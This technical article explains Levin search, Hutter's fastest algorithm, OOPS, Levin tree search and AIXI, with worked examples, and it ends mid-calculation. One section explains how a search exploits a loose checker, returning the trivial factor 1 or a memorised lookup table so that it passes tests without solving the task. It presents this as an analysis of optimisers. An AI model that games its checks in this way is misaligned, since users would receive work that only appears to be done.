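# Levin search, AIXI and the Gödel machine: universal problem solvers with known designs and hard-to-predict behaviour

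## What universal problem solvers are, and what it means to predict them

A universal problem solver is a single fixed procedure proved to perform close to the best that any procedure of a stated kind could, over a very broad class of problems or environments. Unlike ordinary software, which is tuned for one job, it has no built-in knowledge of particular subjects such as chess, protein folding or French grammar. The three best known are Levin search (1973), AIXI (2000) and the Gödel machine (2003). The complete design of each fits in a few lines of mathematics or a short program, but each is either impossible to compute or far too slow to run in full.

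This combination makes them good test cases for the old question of how well we can predict a system's behaviour from its mechanism. The mechanism is the complete specification, meaning the program or defining equation with every parameter. The behaviour is what the system does when it runs, including any changes it makes to itself. These designs have no hidden parts, so a forecaster who gets one wrong can't blame something hidden, as they always can with a brain or a company.

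### Where the three designs came from

Much of the theory goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount an exchange he had there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy suggested that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied with a problem that did not seem to fit, predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning. Levin search grew out of McCarthy's kind of problem, and AIXI grew out of Solomonoff's.

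Solomonoff sketched his solution in a report of November 1960 and developed it at length in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). He gave each sequence a prior, a weight assigned before seeing any data, based on the lengths of the programs that produce the sequence. Shorter programs contribute more weight. To predict, one keeps the programs that agree with the data so far and combines their predictions by weight. The result is a universal mixture, a weighted sum over all hypotheses in a very broad class, each with a nonzero weight.

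Levin search, the oldest of the three designs, takes up one sentence of a two-page note, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973). The note is mainly about problems whose answers are quick to check, and it shows that a fast method for any one of six examples would give a fast method for all such problems. Near the end it states, without proof, that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest added term. The algorithm runs all possible programs side by side, in unequal shares of time, and checks each answer they produce.

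Levin's note does not cite Solomonoff. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin developed his own version of the universal prior to study randomness and complexity, not as a response to Solomonoff. The two met in Boston in 1978 and became friends. Solomonoff then enthusiastically took up the search method, since it was the best available way to approximate his prior, and probably wrote down the first proof of Levin's theorem.

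AIXI builds directly on Solomonoff's predictor, which Hutter put inside a decision-maker in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000). An environment is whatever receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Hutter's agent does not know which environment it faces, so it considers all the computable ones, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter first called the model AIξ and acknowledged in the abstract that it was uncomputable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledges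 that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research grant had paid for much of Hutter's work on AIXI, released the first version of the third design, the Gödel machine, on 25 September 2003. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that carries a formal account of its own hardware, its own code and its utility function, the quantity it is built to maximise. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving a target theorem, roughly that making the rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. It searches for these proofs using an extension of Levin search. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) says that the optimality results for Levin search and a later algorithm by Hutter "may be viewed as academic exercises", because they ignore constant slowdowns that can be enormous.

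### Programs, codes and lengths

Here, a program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads and acts on. The standard idealised machine is the Turing machine, a simple device with a finite set of rules and unlimited tape to write on. Some Turing machines are universal. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, define these as machines that can emulate every other: for each Turing machine, there is a fixed string that, when placed before any input, makes the universal machine compute what the other machine would have computed from that input. Ordinary programming languages have the same power, given unlimited memory. The universal machine used to measure program lengths is called the reference machine. It is in effect the programming language, and l(p) is the number of bits in program p.

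Program lengths can serve as weights only if each program marks its own end. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. If A is 10, B is 110, C is 1 and D is 0, the stream 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. If instead A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111, a reader can decode any stream from left to right, identifying each symbol as soon as its last bit arrives. The second code is prefix-free, meaning no codeword is the beginning of another.

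Prefix-free codes obey Kraft's inequality, which says that if each codeword of length l has weight 2⁻ˡ, the weights add up to at most 1. In the example, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. The weights therefore behave like probabilities, and each is the chance that a run of fair coin tosses spells out its codeword. If every string could be a codeword, the sum would diverge, because the 2ⁿ strings of length n, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, would add 1 for each length. Solomonoff ran into this problem in his first report and fixed it with an ad hoc correction.

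The weights depend on the code. Sunehag and Hutter imagine a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A binary code that first separates vegetables from fruit gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with three letters, one for each object, gives each object probability 1/3 for the same box.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts:

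K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }, where U is the reference machine.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate Kolmogorov complexity with a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. The loop needs little more than the bits that encode the number 10,000. The first n digits of π look patternless, but a short program can print them too, and its length grows only logarithmically with n. Such strings are rare because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Among strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

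K depends on the choice of programming language only up to an additive constant. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program that prints x gives a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which does not depend on x. The same argument works with the languages swapped. This result is the invariance theorem, and it means that the choice of language matters little for long strings, but it guarantees little for short ones. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, and Grünwald and Vitányi regard the statement that a particular string has complexity b as not very meaningful on its own.

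### Incomputable, or only intractable

Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and loops forever if H outputs yes or stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but someone may still be able to work out by reasoning whether a particular program halts.

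Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(x) of the shortest program that prints x, is also uncomputable. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that finding the shortest program would require running all the candidates, and some of them never halt, so the search may never end. A program can still approximate K(x) from above by running all the candidates in parallel and lowering its estimate whenever a shorter one prints x. The estimate eventually reaches the true value and stays there, but nothing indicates when this has happened. Grünwald and Vitányi quote the statisticians Barron and Cover on this point: "You know, but you do not know you know". A quantity is called limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on it.

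A problem is intractable when an algorithm for it exists but takes too much work to be practical. This is a weaker limitation than having no algorithm at all, a distinction Levin drew at the start of his note. Soviet mathematicians called the usual cause *perebor*, or brute-force search. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) gives the example of a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. One way to find out whether any assignment makes the formula true is to try all 2ⁿ of them. With a hundred variables and a billion trials a second, that could take about forty trillion years.

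But a problem that is intractable for every known method may still have a fast algorithm, unless someone has proved that none exists. Trakhtenbrot recalls that linear programming was among the most famous *perebor* problems until Khachiyan found a fast algorithm for it in 1979. Genewein and colleagues include candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in their list of AI results from 2026. This hypothesis is the conjecture that the work of solving logical formulas like Trakhtenbrot's must grow exponentially with the number of variables. No such discovery, however, could make K computable.

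Levin search is a program that anyone can run, but its running time includes a constant factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program it needs to find. AIXI is incomputable. A Gödel machine is also a program, but whether it will ever find a proof worth acting on is the same kind of question as whether a program halts.

### Five things one may want to foresee

"Can we predict it?" covers several questions, and an open-source chess program such as Stockfish is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

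One may want to know the program's next move. Anyone with the source can run a copy on the same position with the same settings and see which move it picks. If the program runs several threads against a clock, variations in timing can change its choice, so the specification has to cover the hardware as well. Predicting the move without doing a comparable amount of computation is much harder. Someone who could do that reliably from reading the source could play as well as the program.

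The result a program will reach is often far easier to predict than the steps it will take. We can be sure that Stockfish will beat a weekend chess player without knowing which moves it will play. That confidence comes mostly from Stockfish's record in past games and has little to do with its source code. For an idealised program that searched every line to the end of the game, we could prove from its mechanism alone that it would win from any winning position. That proof doesn't apply to real programs, because they cut the search short.

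Sometimes a bound on running time or on the number of errors is enough. A plain search six moves deep, with at most thirty legal moves in each position, reaches at most 30⁶ final positions, or 729 million. For errors, Solomonoff proved a bound on his predictor in 1978. If a computable process generates the data, the expected squared gaps between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones add up to a finite total over the whole infinite sequence, and the total is small for simple processes. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence whose even-numbered digits come from π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The predictor becomes nearly certain of the digits from π and settles at even odds on the random ones. The bound limits the total error but does not show when the last large error will occur.

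Other properties hold on all inputs, such as never making an illegal move. A million legal games do not prove such a property, because a single illegal move in a later game would refute it. The source code is more useful here than any record of past games, because a programmer can examine the routine that generates moves and prove that it produces only legal ones, whatever the rest of the program does with them.

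The last of the five things to predict is the system's future code. This matters little for Stockfish, which does not alter itself during a game and changes only when its developers release a new version. For a Gödel machine, it may be the most important of the five, because a rewrite can replace everything, including the proof searcher that approved it. Any forecast that relied on the old code then needs a new argument.

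A good answer to one of these five questions may help very little in answering another. All five apply to Levin search, AIXI and the Gödel machine, and the answers differ considerably between the designs.

### Having a description and being able to use it

A system with a short description can still be hard to understand, because we may not have the description, or may have it and be unable to reason from it.

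A string may have a short program that nobody knows. A million digits from deep inside π have a brief description, but they look like noise to someone who isn't told where they came from. K is incomputable, so no general procedure will always find the shortest program. People also often have a program that is long. For example, the neural network that Stockfish uses to judge chess positions is public, and it consists of millions of numbers.

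A short program can also be hard to predict even when we have all of its code. A few lines are enough to search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop if one is found. Any programmer could understand the program in a minute, yet until Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994, nobody could say whether it would ever stop. Proving that it never stops took a large body of new mathematics about elliptic curves, none of which appears in the code.

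A program's length can even make it easier to predict. Chess players have tables that give the outcome under perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. The tables fill many terabytes, and anyone can look up the next move in them. A program that searches every line of play to the end fits on a page and would play the same moves if it broke ties the same way, but working out one of its moves by hand could take longer than a lifetime.

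## Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm: trying every program and checking the answer

Levin search divides its time among all programs, checks the answers they produce, and stops at the first one that passes. It suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a factor of 8,051, where one division shows whether a proposed number is right. In *Towards Practical Universal Search* (2010), Schaul and Schmidhuber call it the asymptotically fastest method when nothing is known about a problem except a fast way to verify solutions. "Asymptotically" means that the guarantee ignores constant factors.

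### The schedule and its time bound

Some programs never halt, so a search that ran them one after another would get stuck. Levin search instead works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. This limit includes the steps needed to check the program's answer. If no answer passes, phase i + 1 restarts all the programs with twice as many steps each.

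By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1, so the programs in phase i use at most 2^i steps in total. Phases 1 through i together use at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than 2^(i+1).

Suppose program p needs t steps to produce a valid answer and have it checked. It succeeds in the first phase i where 2^(i − l(p)) is at least t. The previous phase gave it too few steps, so 2^i is at most 2 × 2^l(p) × t, and the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^l(p) × t steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, repeats a derivation by Solomonoff that has a 2 in place of the 4, because it assumes that p finishes exactly as its allowance runs out. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version without restarts, in which each program keeps a fixed share 2^(−l(p)) of the machine's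 time, so p finishes after at most 2^l(p) × t steps.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs nobody has written. The multiplier 2^l(p) doesn't depend on the size of the number to be factored, so Levin search's running time grows at the same rate as that of the best possible method. But for a 100-byte program, the multiplier is 2^800, a number with 241 digits.

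Levin search fits on a page, but how fast its running time grows depends on P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in mathematics. The question is, in effect, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. If so, Levin search already solves all such problems quickly whenever an answer exists. Otherwise, no program solves all of them quickly.

A better schedule would not remove the exponential factor. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proved a lower bound for all methods, including Levin search, that learn about a candidate program only from its score. The score measures how much of the target output the program reproduces. In one of Silva's constructions, k settings in a program encode a hidden binary number, and every wrong combination scores zero. A search that uses only scores then needs at least (2^k + 1)/2 trials on average, which is more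 than half a million for 20 settings. A method that uses the first term of the target output can calculate the number with a few arithmetic operations per setting. Silva also proved, under stated conditions, that each bit of structural knowledge built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to score.

### A race between two programs

In the 8,051 example, the check could accept any factor except 1 and 8,051 itself. One program tries divisors from 2 upwards and eventually prints 83. A longer program looks for two squares that differ by 8,051, starting just above the square root of 8,051. It immediately finds 90² − 7² and prints 90 + 7, which is 97. Both answers are valid, since 83 × 97 = 8,051.

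Suppose the first program is 10 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, while the second is 14 bits long and needs 100. Real programs would be longer, but the arithmetic would be the same. The table shows how many steps each program receives. The last column shows this for the first program on a reference machine where that program is 3 bits longer.

| Phase | First program, 10 bits (needs 1,000) | Second program, 14 bits (needs 100) | First program at 13 bits (needs 1,000) |
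|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 512 | 32 | 64 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 64 | 128 |
| 21 | 2,048 | 128 | 256 |
| 22 | 4,096 | 256 | 512 |
| 23 | 8,192 | 512 | 1,024 |

On the original machine, the first program succeeds in phase 20, one phase before the second would, and the search prints 83. By then the search may have used nearly 2.1 million steps, although the first program needs only 1,000. On the other machine, the first program would not succeed until phase 23. If nothing else changes, the second program succeeds first, in phase 21, and the search prints 97. The same theorem applies to both searches, and both outputs pass the same check.

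Each extra bit of length delays a program as much as a doubling of its running time. Levin turned this trade-off into a measure called Kt in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). The Kt of an object, in bits, is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t over the programs p that produce it in t steps. Levin states there that trying answers in order of increasing Kt, rather than increasing length, gives the fastest search up to a constant factor. The first program above scores about 19.97 on this scale and the second about 20.64. The phases round these figures up to whole numbers, so two programs can also succeed in the same phase. The output then depends on the order in which the phase runs them, so a forecaster needs to know that order too.

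Li and Vitányi call the phase schedule SEARCH in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. Their alternative, SIMPLE, numbers the programs and has no phases. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The thousandth program therefore gets one step in 2^1000. SEARCH slows the same program by a factor of only about a million, times a constant, because the number k can be encoded in at most about 2 log₂ k bits.

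Hutter noticed that the gap is much smaller than this in theory. SEARCH is a program, so it appears on SIMPLE's list, and SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor that depends on SEARCH's position there. Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice because the constant is large. The first program to produce a correct answer under SIMPLE may therefore be a copy of SEARCH that is running the actual solver inside it.

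### Hutter's algorithm: a proof in place of a check

Many problems have no quick check. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n matrices, and estimates that verifying a product takes about as long as computing it. Hutter's algorithm therefore relies on a proof about the program instead of a check on its answer. The user supplies an input x and p*, a slow program or formal specification that defines the right output. Three processes then run in parallel.

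Process A receives 10 per cent of the time and works through all the proofs in a fixed formal system, in order of length. Some of these proofs show that a program p always gives the same output as p* and never takes longer than a time bound t_p. When A finds such a proof, it adds p and t_p to a list. Process B also receives 10 per cent. It computes the listed time bounds for the input x, dividing its time among them by length as Levin search does, and records the lowest bound so far. Process C receives the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, choosing the program again at each doubling. The first program to finish within its allotted steps supplies the output.

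For every program p with such a proof, Hutter derives the bound

total time ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its allowance doubles until it exceeds t_p(x), and by the time the last run ends, C has used at most 4 × t_p(x) steps. Because C gets 80 per cent of the machine's time, those steps take at most 5 × t_p(x).

The other two terms still contain exponentially large constants. The constant d_p is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), but it multiplies only the time needed to compute the time bound, which for ordinary algorithms is a trivial calculation such as working out 2n³. The additive constant c_p accounts for the time spent finding the proof, and it grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length, times the length squared. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, makes c_p about 10^309 steps even on generous assumptions. Schmidhuber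 remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe.

Since process A does not depend on the input, a user with many inputs can keep its list and incur c_p only once. The benefit would come on very large inputs. If a method exists for multiplying matrices in about n² log n steps and has the required proof, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of 5 of that method's time, plus a constant, even if nobody knows the method.

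Chedid proposes a simpler variant that searches through proofs as Levin search does, and derives a running time of t_p(x) multiplied by roughly the square of the proof's length, with no additive constant. The derivation assumes that the search ends by time t_p(x), but Chedid's schedule cannot write out a proof of length L until its time limit reaches L × 2^L, so on small inputs the running time is still exponential in the proof's length.

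Hutter also considers wrapping his algorithm around the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*. The resulting program satisfies the time bound above, and it is still among the shortest for the function because the wrapper adds only a fixed number of bits. However, a reader can't tell from the program's text which method it will end up using.

### Blum's speed-up theorem

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any computable degree of speed-up, such as an exponential one, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that degree on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the replacement, so the sequence of faster programs never ends.

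This is compatible with Hutter's result, which promises to come within a constant factor only of programs that have a proof of correctness. When Hutter's algorithm is applied to one of Blum's functions, it is itself a program for that function, so an exponentially faster program exists. If the formal system could prove that this faster program agrees with p*, Hutter's algorithm would be slower than it by at most a constant factor, which the exponential gap makes impossible on large inputs. So the system contains no such proof. A stronger formal system may prove some of the faster programs correct, but the same argument applies to it.

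The theorem does not apply to Levin search, because problems whose answers can be checked quickly always have a program that is optimal up to a constant factor.

### What one can know before the search runs

Correctness is the easiest property of Levin search to predict. For every input, the search prints only answers that have passed the check, whichever program produced them. We can establish this by reading the few lines that perform the check and stop the search, without examining the programs it runs.

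The correctness of Hutter's algorithm depends on its formal system. If the system proved a false statement about some program, the algorithm might run that program and print a wrong output. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with noticing that the algorithm's correctness cannot be proved within the system. Such a proof would also prove the system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter's own argument for correctness works because it is made outside the system.

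We can also predict that Levin search will eventually find a valid answer if one exists, because some program simply prints it. If none exists, the search runs forever, and an observer cannot distinguish that from a search that needs more time. Hutter's algorithm begins with p* as the program to run, so it halts on any input on which p* halts.

Any solver we already know gives an upper limit on the search's running time. The 10-bit program in the example guarantees an answer within about 4.1 million steps. But some program we have never thought of may succeed earlier, so to say exactly when the search will stop, we would have to rule out every other program in every earlier phase, which in practice means running them.

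Which program will win is unknown for the same reason. The schedule shows which program runs at step one million, but not whether it will print anything useful. A shortcut could beat Levin search by at most a constant factor, because a forecasting program that reliably printed valid answers would itself be on Levin's list. That factor may be astronomically large, so shortcuts could still be very useful, but no forecaster can have a better growth rate.

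When several answers are valid, as with 83 and 97, we can know that Levin search will output a correct one without knowing which. Hutter's algorithm is more predictable. Every program on its list computes the same function as p*, so it will output whatever p* would, which we can find out by running p*. The only things left to predict are which program will produce the output and when it will finish. Neither algorithm rewrites its own code, so the code of both will stay the same.

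These guarantees cover only the printed answer, not what the candidate programs do while they run. This limitation is harmless on an isolated machine that wipes its memory after each trial. Schmidhuber limits the guarantees of a later search method to environments that the search can reset, and notes that resetting may not be possible with a real robot.

### When the check is looser than intended

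Suppose the programmer forgets to exclude 1 and 8,051 from the acceptable factors. A program that prints 1 then passes the check. Few programs are shorter or faster, so the search finds it in an early phase and returns a useless answer, even though the theorem still holds.

The schedule makes this kind of failure likely. Levin search favours short, fast programs, so it will find any loophole that a short program can exploit before it finds a long, slow solution of the intended kind. We can predict this tendency from the mechanism alone, but predicting the particular loophole is harder, because a programmer who knew all the loopholes would have written a check that excluded them.

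Tests on examples are a common kind of loose check. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) adapts Levin search to tasks that involve chance, where checking means repeating trials until a candidate has met a chosen tolerance with a chosen level of confidence. If the task has only a few instances, a candidate can pass by memorising the answers in a lookup table. The number of tests matters because Levin search gives less time to longer programs. Suppose a general solution takes 200 bits and each table entry takes 10. If the running times are similar, the search will find a table for 15 tests, which needs 150 bits, well before the general solution, but with 25 tests the table needs 250 bits and the search will find the general solution first.

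Silva's test applies this idea to programs that generate number sequences. A program must be shorter than the data it reproduces, which rules out a stored copy, and it must predict terms not used in the search. Silva's system, which combines several search methods, found programs that passed for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, or 606 of 2,095 after removing duplicates. Passing is strong evidence that a program has captured the rule, but the program could still get a later term wrong.

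### Bias-optimality and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Levin search weights programs by length, but the same scheduling works with any probability distribution P over programs. Schmidhuber calls P the searcher's bias. He calls a search bias-optimal if, whenever some program p solves the problem in t steps, the search solves it within t / P(p) steps. An n-bias-optimal search may take n times as long. If p has probability 1/1,000 and needs 50 steps, a bias-optimal search must find a solution within 50,000 steps, and an 8-bias-optimal search within 400,000.

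Levin search starts from scratch on every problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) takes a series of problems and stores each successful program permanently. On each new problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. Either kind can call or copy the stored code, and can change the probabilities of the instructions that come next. Apart from hardware overheads, OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, because it can lose a factor of 2 by splitting its time, another by repeatedly doubling its time limit, and a third by undoing the effects of each trial.

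Schmidhuber tested OOPS in 2002 on an ordinary 1.5 GHz computer, giving it 73 basic instructions. The main task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Without preparation, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

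Schmidhuber first gave OOPS 30 easier tasks, in which it had to write n ones followed by n twos. For the first five, OOPS kept extending one clumsy program that did not work in general. At the sixth, finding a new program that handled all six cases was quicker than extending the old one, and the new program was short, recursive and worked for every n. Reaching it took about 0.3 days, and the other 24 tasks took about 20 milliseconds. On the Hanoi puzzles, OOPS first found what Schmidhuber calls "somewhat bizarre" code that worked for one and two disks. After about three days in all, it found a ten-instruction program that worked for three disks, and this program also solved every larger case up to 30. The whole search took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

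The change at the sixth task is an example of the lookup-table effect in a real search. Programs that didn't work on larger cases passed the tests on small ones, until there were so many cases that the general program was quicker to find. Nothing in the code of OOPS indicates that this would happen at the sixth task.

It was also hard to guess how OOPS would reuse its earlier work. The Hanoi program begins with three instructions that raise the probability of the instructions used in the program for ones and twos, but it never calls that program. The instructions made more probable happened to be useful for writing another recursive procedure, and Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster. These were toy problems, and Schmidhuber had tuned the instruction set to suit them. But they show that even a search with a fixed core raises the question of what code it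 will run later, because each stored program changes what the search will try next. Schmidhuber later used OOPS to search for proofs in the Gödel machine.

### Learned models as guides

OOPS learns by storing programs. Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s that experience could speed up Levin search by giving useful programs shorter codes, and researchers now get a similar effect with neural networks. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend Levin's bound to agents built on language models, for tasks with a checker. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the information that the training data share with the solution, so twenty shared bits could make the search about a million times faster. They also note that a system with unlimited computing time need not learn anything, since it can solve every checkable task by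 brute force.

Levin tree search, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a practical descendant of Levin search. It looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as the moves that solve a puzzle. A learned model, called the policy, gives each action a probability, and the probability π of a position is the product of the probabilities of the actions leading to it. The search always expands the position with the lowest value of (d + 1)/π, where d is the number of actions so far. If a solution has the value C, the search expands at most C positions before reaching it, for much the same reason as in Levin search. Each path explored by then contains at most C × π positions, where π is the probability of the path's last position, and the probabilities of separate paths add up to at most 1. A solution nine actions deep with probability 1/1,000 therefore takes at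 most 10,000 expansions.

Researchers can also use the bound as a training objective, since a policy that makes C smaller makes the search shorter. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) replaces the neural network with a model from data compression, which makes it easier to guarantee that training converges.

Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tested a version of Levin tree search that in effect starts a new search at every position it reaches. It divides its effort between these searches using two signals, one from clusters of connected positions and the other from a learned estimate of the distance to the goal. On 100 test problems from CraftWorld, a game about gathering materials and making objects from them, plain Levin tree search expanded 306,224 positions on average and the new version expanded 1,348. Both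 solved every problem. Part of the difference may come from training, because each method learned from its own searches. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the new version reduced expansions only from 1,914 to 1,736, while weighted A*, an older method, expanded 1,201.

With a learned policy, the rule for choosing the next position still fits on one line, but the search order depends on many trained numbers. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a solution. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) used language models as the policy and stopped at the first answer the model marked as final. Its bound therefore limits the number of steps to a final answer, whether or not that answer is right. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Levin tree search produced correct proofs for 70.4 per cent of a set of logic problems, compared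 with 49.0 per cent for a search that followed the most promising branch first.

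## AIXI: the equation, a worked choice and its computable versions

Levin search needs a way to check whether an answer is correct, and many tasks have none. For example, someone playing an unfamiliar game has to move before knowing the rules, and learns only how many points each move earned. AIXI is Hutter's definition of the best way to act in that situation, and it combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner.

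### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor gives each string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

M(x) is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its program. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(xa) / M(x) to a being the next symbol.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence, and the predictor always bets on the symbol to which this method gives the highest probability. The predictor then makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. The program agrees with all the data, so the weight of the sequence so far never drops below 2^(−100). Whenever the predictor bets wrongly, it had given the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the weight at least halves. Since the weight starts at no more than 1, it can halve at most 100 times.

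When the data involve chance, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state that if this predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make E + O(√E), where O(√E) is at most a constant times √E. The excess becomes a negligible share of the total as E grows. Solomonoff's 1978 bound limits the squared gaps between predicted and true probabilities. For a binary sequence, their expected total is at most about 0.35 × K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true process μ.

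The predictor's confidence can drop even late in a regular sequence. After exactly a million 1s, it gives noticeable weight to a 0, because "print a million 1s and then a 0" is a short program. After 7,340,912 of them, it gives a 0 less weight, because that number takes more bits to describe.

### Building the equation

In each cycle t, AIXI outputs an action aₜ, and its environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a number typed in by a supervisor. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

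Each hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the actions one at a time and outputs a percept after each. The universal mixture ξ adds up the weights of the programs that fit:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p that output e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

These programs contain no randomness, but the mixture still covers environments that involve chance. A game with ten coin tosses corresponds to 1,024 programs, one for each possible series of results. Each is about ten bits longer than a program that encodes the rules alone.

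Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI discards programs that disagree with the history and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Sunehag and Hutter derive this rule from a requirement they call time consistency, under which an observation that agrees with the program the agent has already chosen should not change that choice. If we describe environments by probabilities instead, the same procedure becomes Bayes' rule. We multiply each environment's weight by the probability it gave to the latest percept, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

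To choose its action in cycle k, AIXI plans ahead to a final cycle m:

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The formula alternates maxima over the actions aₖ to aₘ with sums over the percepts eₖ to eₘ. "Arg max" means the formula returns the action that achieves the outermost maximum, not the amount of reward.

The formula is easiest to evaluate from the end. For every history that could precede the final cycle, we find the action with the highest expected reward. We then move back one cycle and find the best action there, assuming AIXI will follow it with the best final action, and so on back to the present. The formula sums over percepts because AIXI does not control them, and maximises over later actions because AIXI will choose each one after seeing the percepts before it.

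With two possible actions, four possible percepts and 20 cycles to go, there are 8^20 possible futures, or about 10^18. This number is huge but finite, so AIXI is uncomputable only because of ξ.

The formula also needs a final cycle. If there isn't a natural one, we can keep the total reward finite by multiplying later rewards by a discount, such as 0.99ⁿ for a reward n cycles ahead. Genewein and colleagues point out that there is no uniquely correct way to trade early rewards against late ones, so the designer has to pick a discount. A complete specification of AIXI includes a reference machine, a horizon or discount, and a rule for breaking ties between equally good actions, and changing any of these can change what AIXI does.

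### A choice between two buttons

The real mixture contains infinitely many programs, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose AIXI can press button a or button b, and there are only two hypotheses, Live and Dead. Button a gives a reward of 1 under Live and 0 under Dead. Button b gives 0.3 under both. The program for Live is 3 bits long and the one for Dead is 5, so their weights are 2^(−3) and 2^(−5), which become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling.

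With one press left, a is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and b is worth 0.3, so AIXI presses a.

Suppose the reward is 0 and the game allows one more press. Live predicted a reward of 1, so AIXI discards it, and the weight of Dead rises to 1. Button a is now worth 0 and b still 0.3, so AIXI switches to b. Anyone who knows the two programs and their outputs could have worked out both presses by hand in advance.

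The number of presses left can matter as much as the weights. Swap the program lengths, so that Live has a weight of 0.2 and Dead has 0.8. With one press to go, AIXI presses b, which is worth 0.3, while a is worth only 0.2. With two presses to go, the values are:

- a first: 0.2 × (1 + 1) + 0.8 × (0 + 0.3) = 0.64
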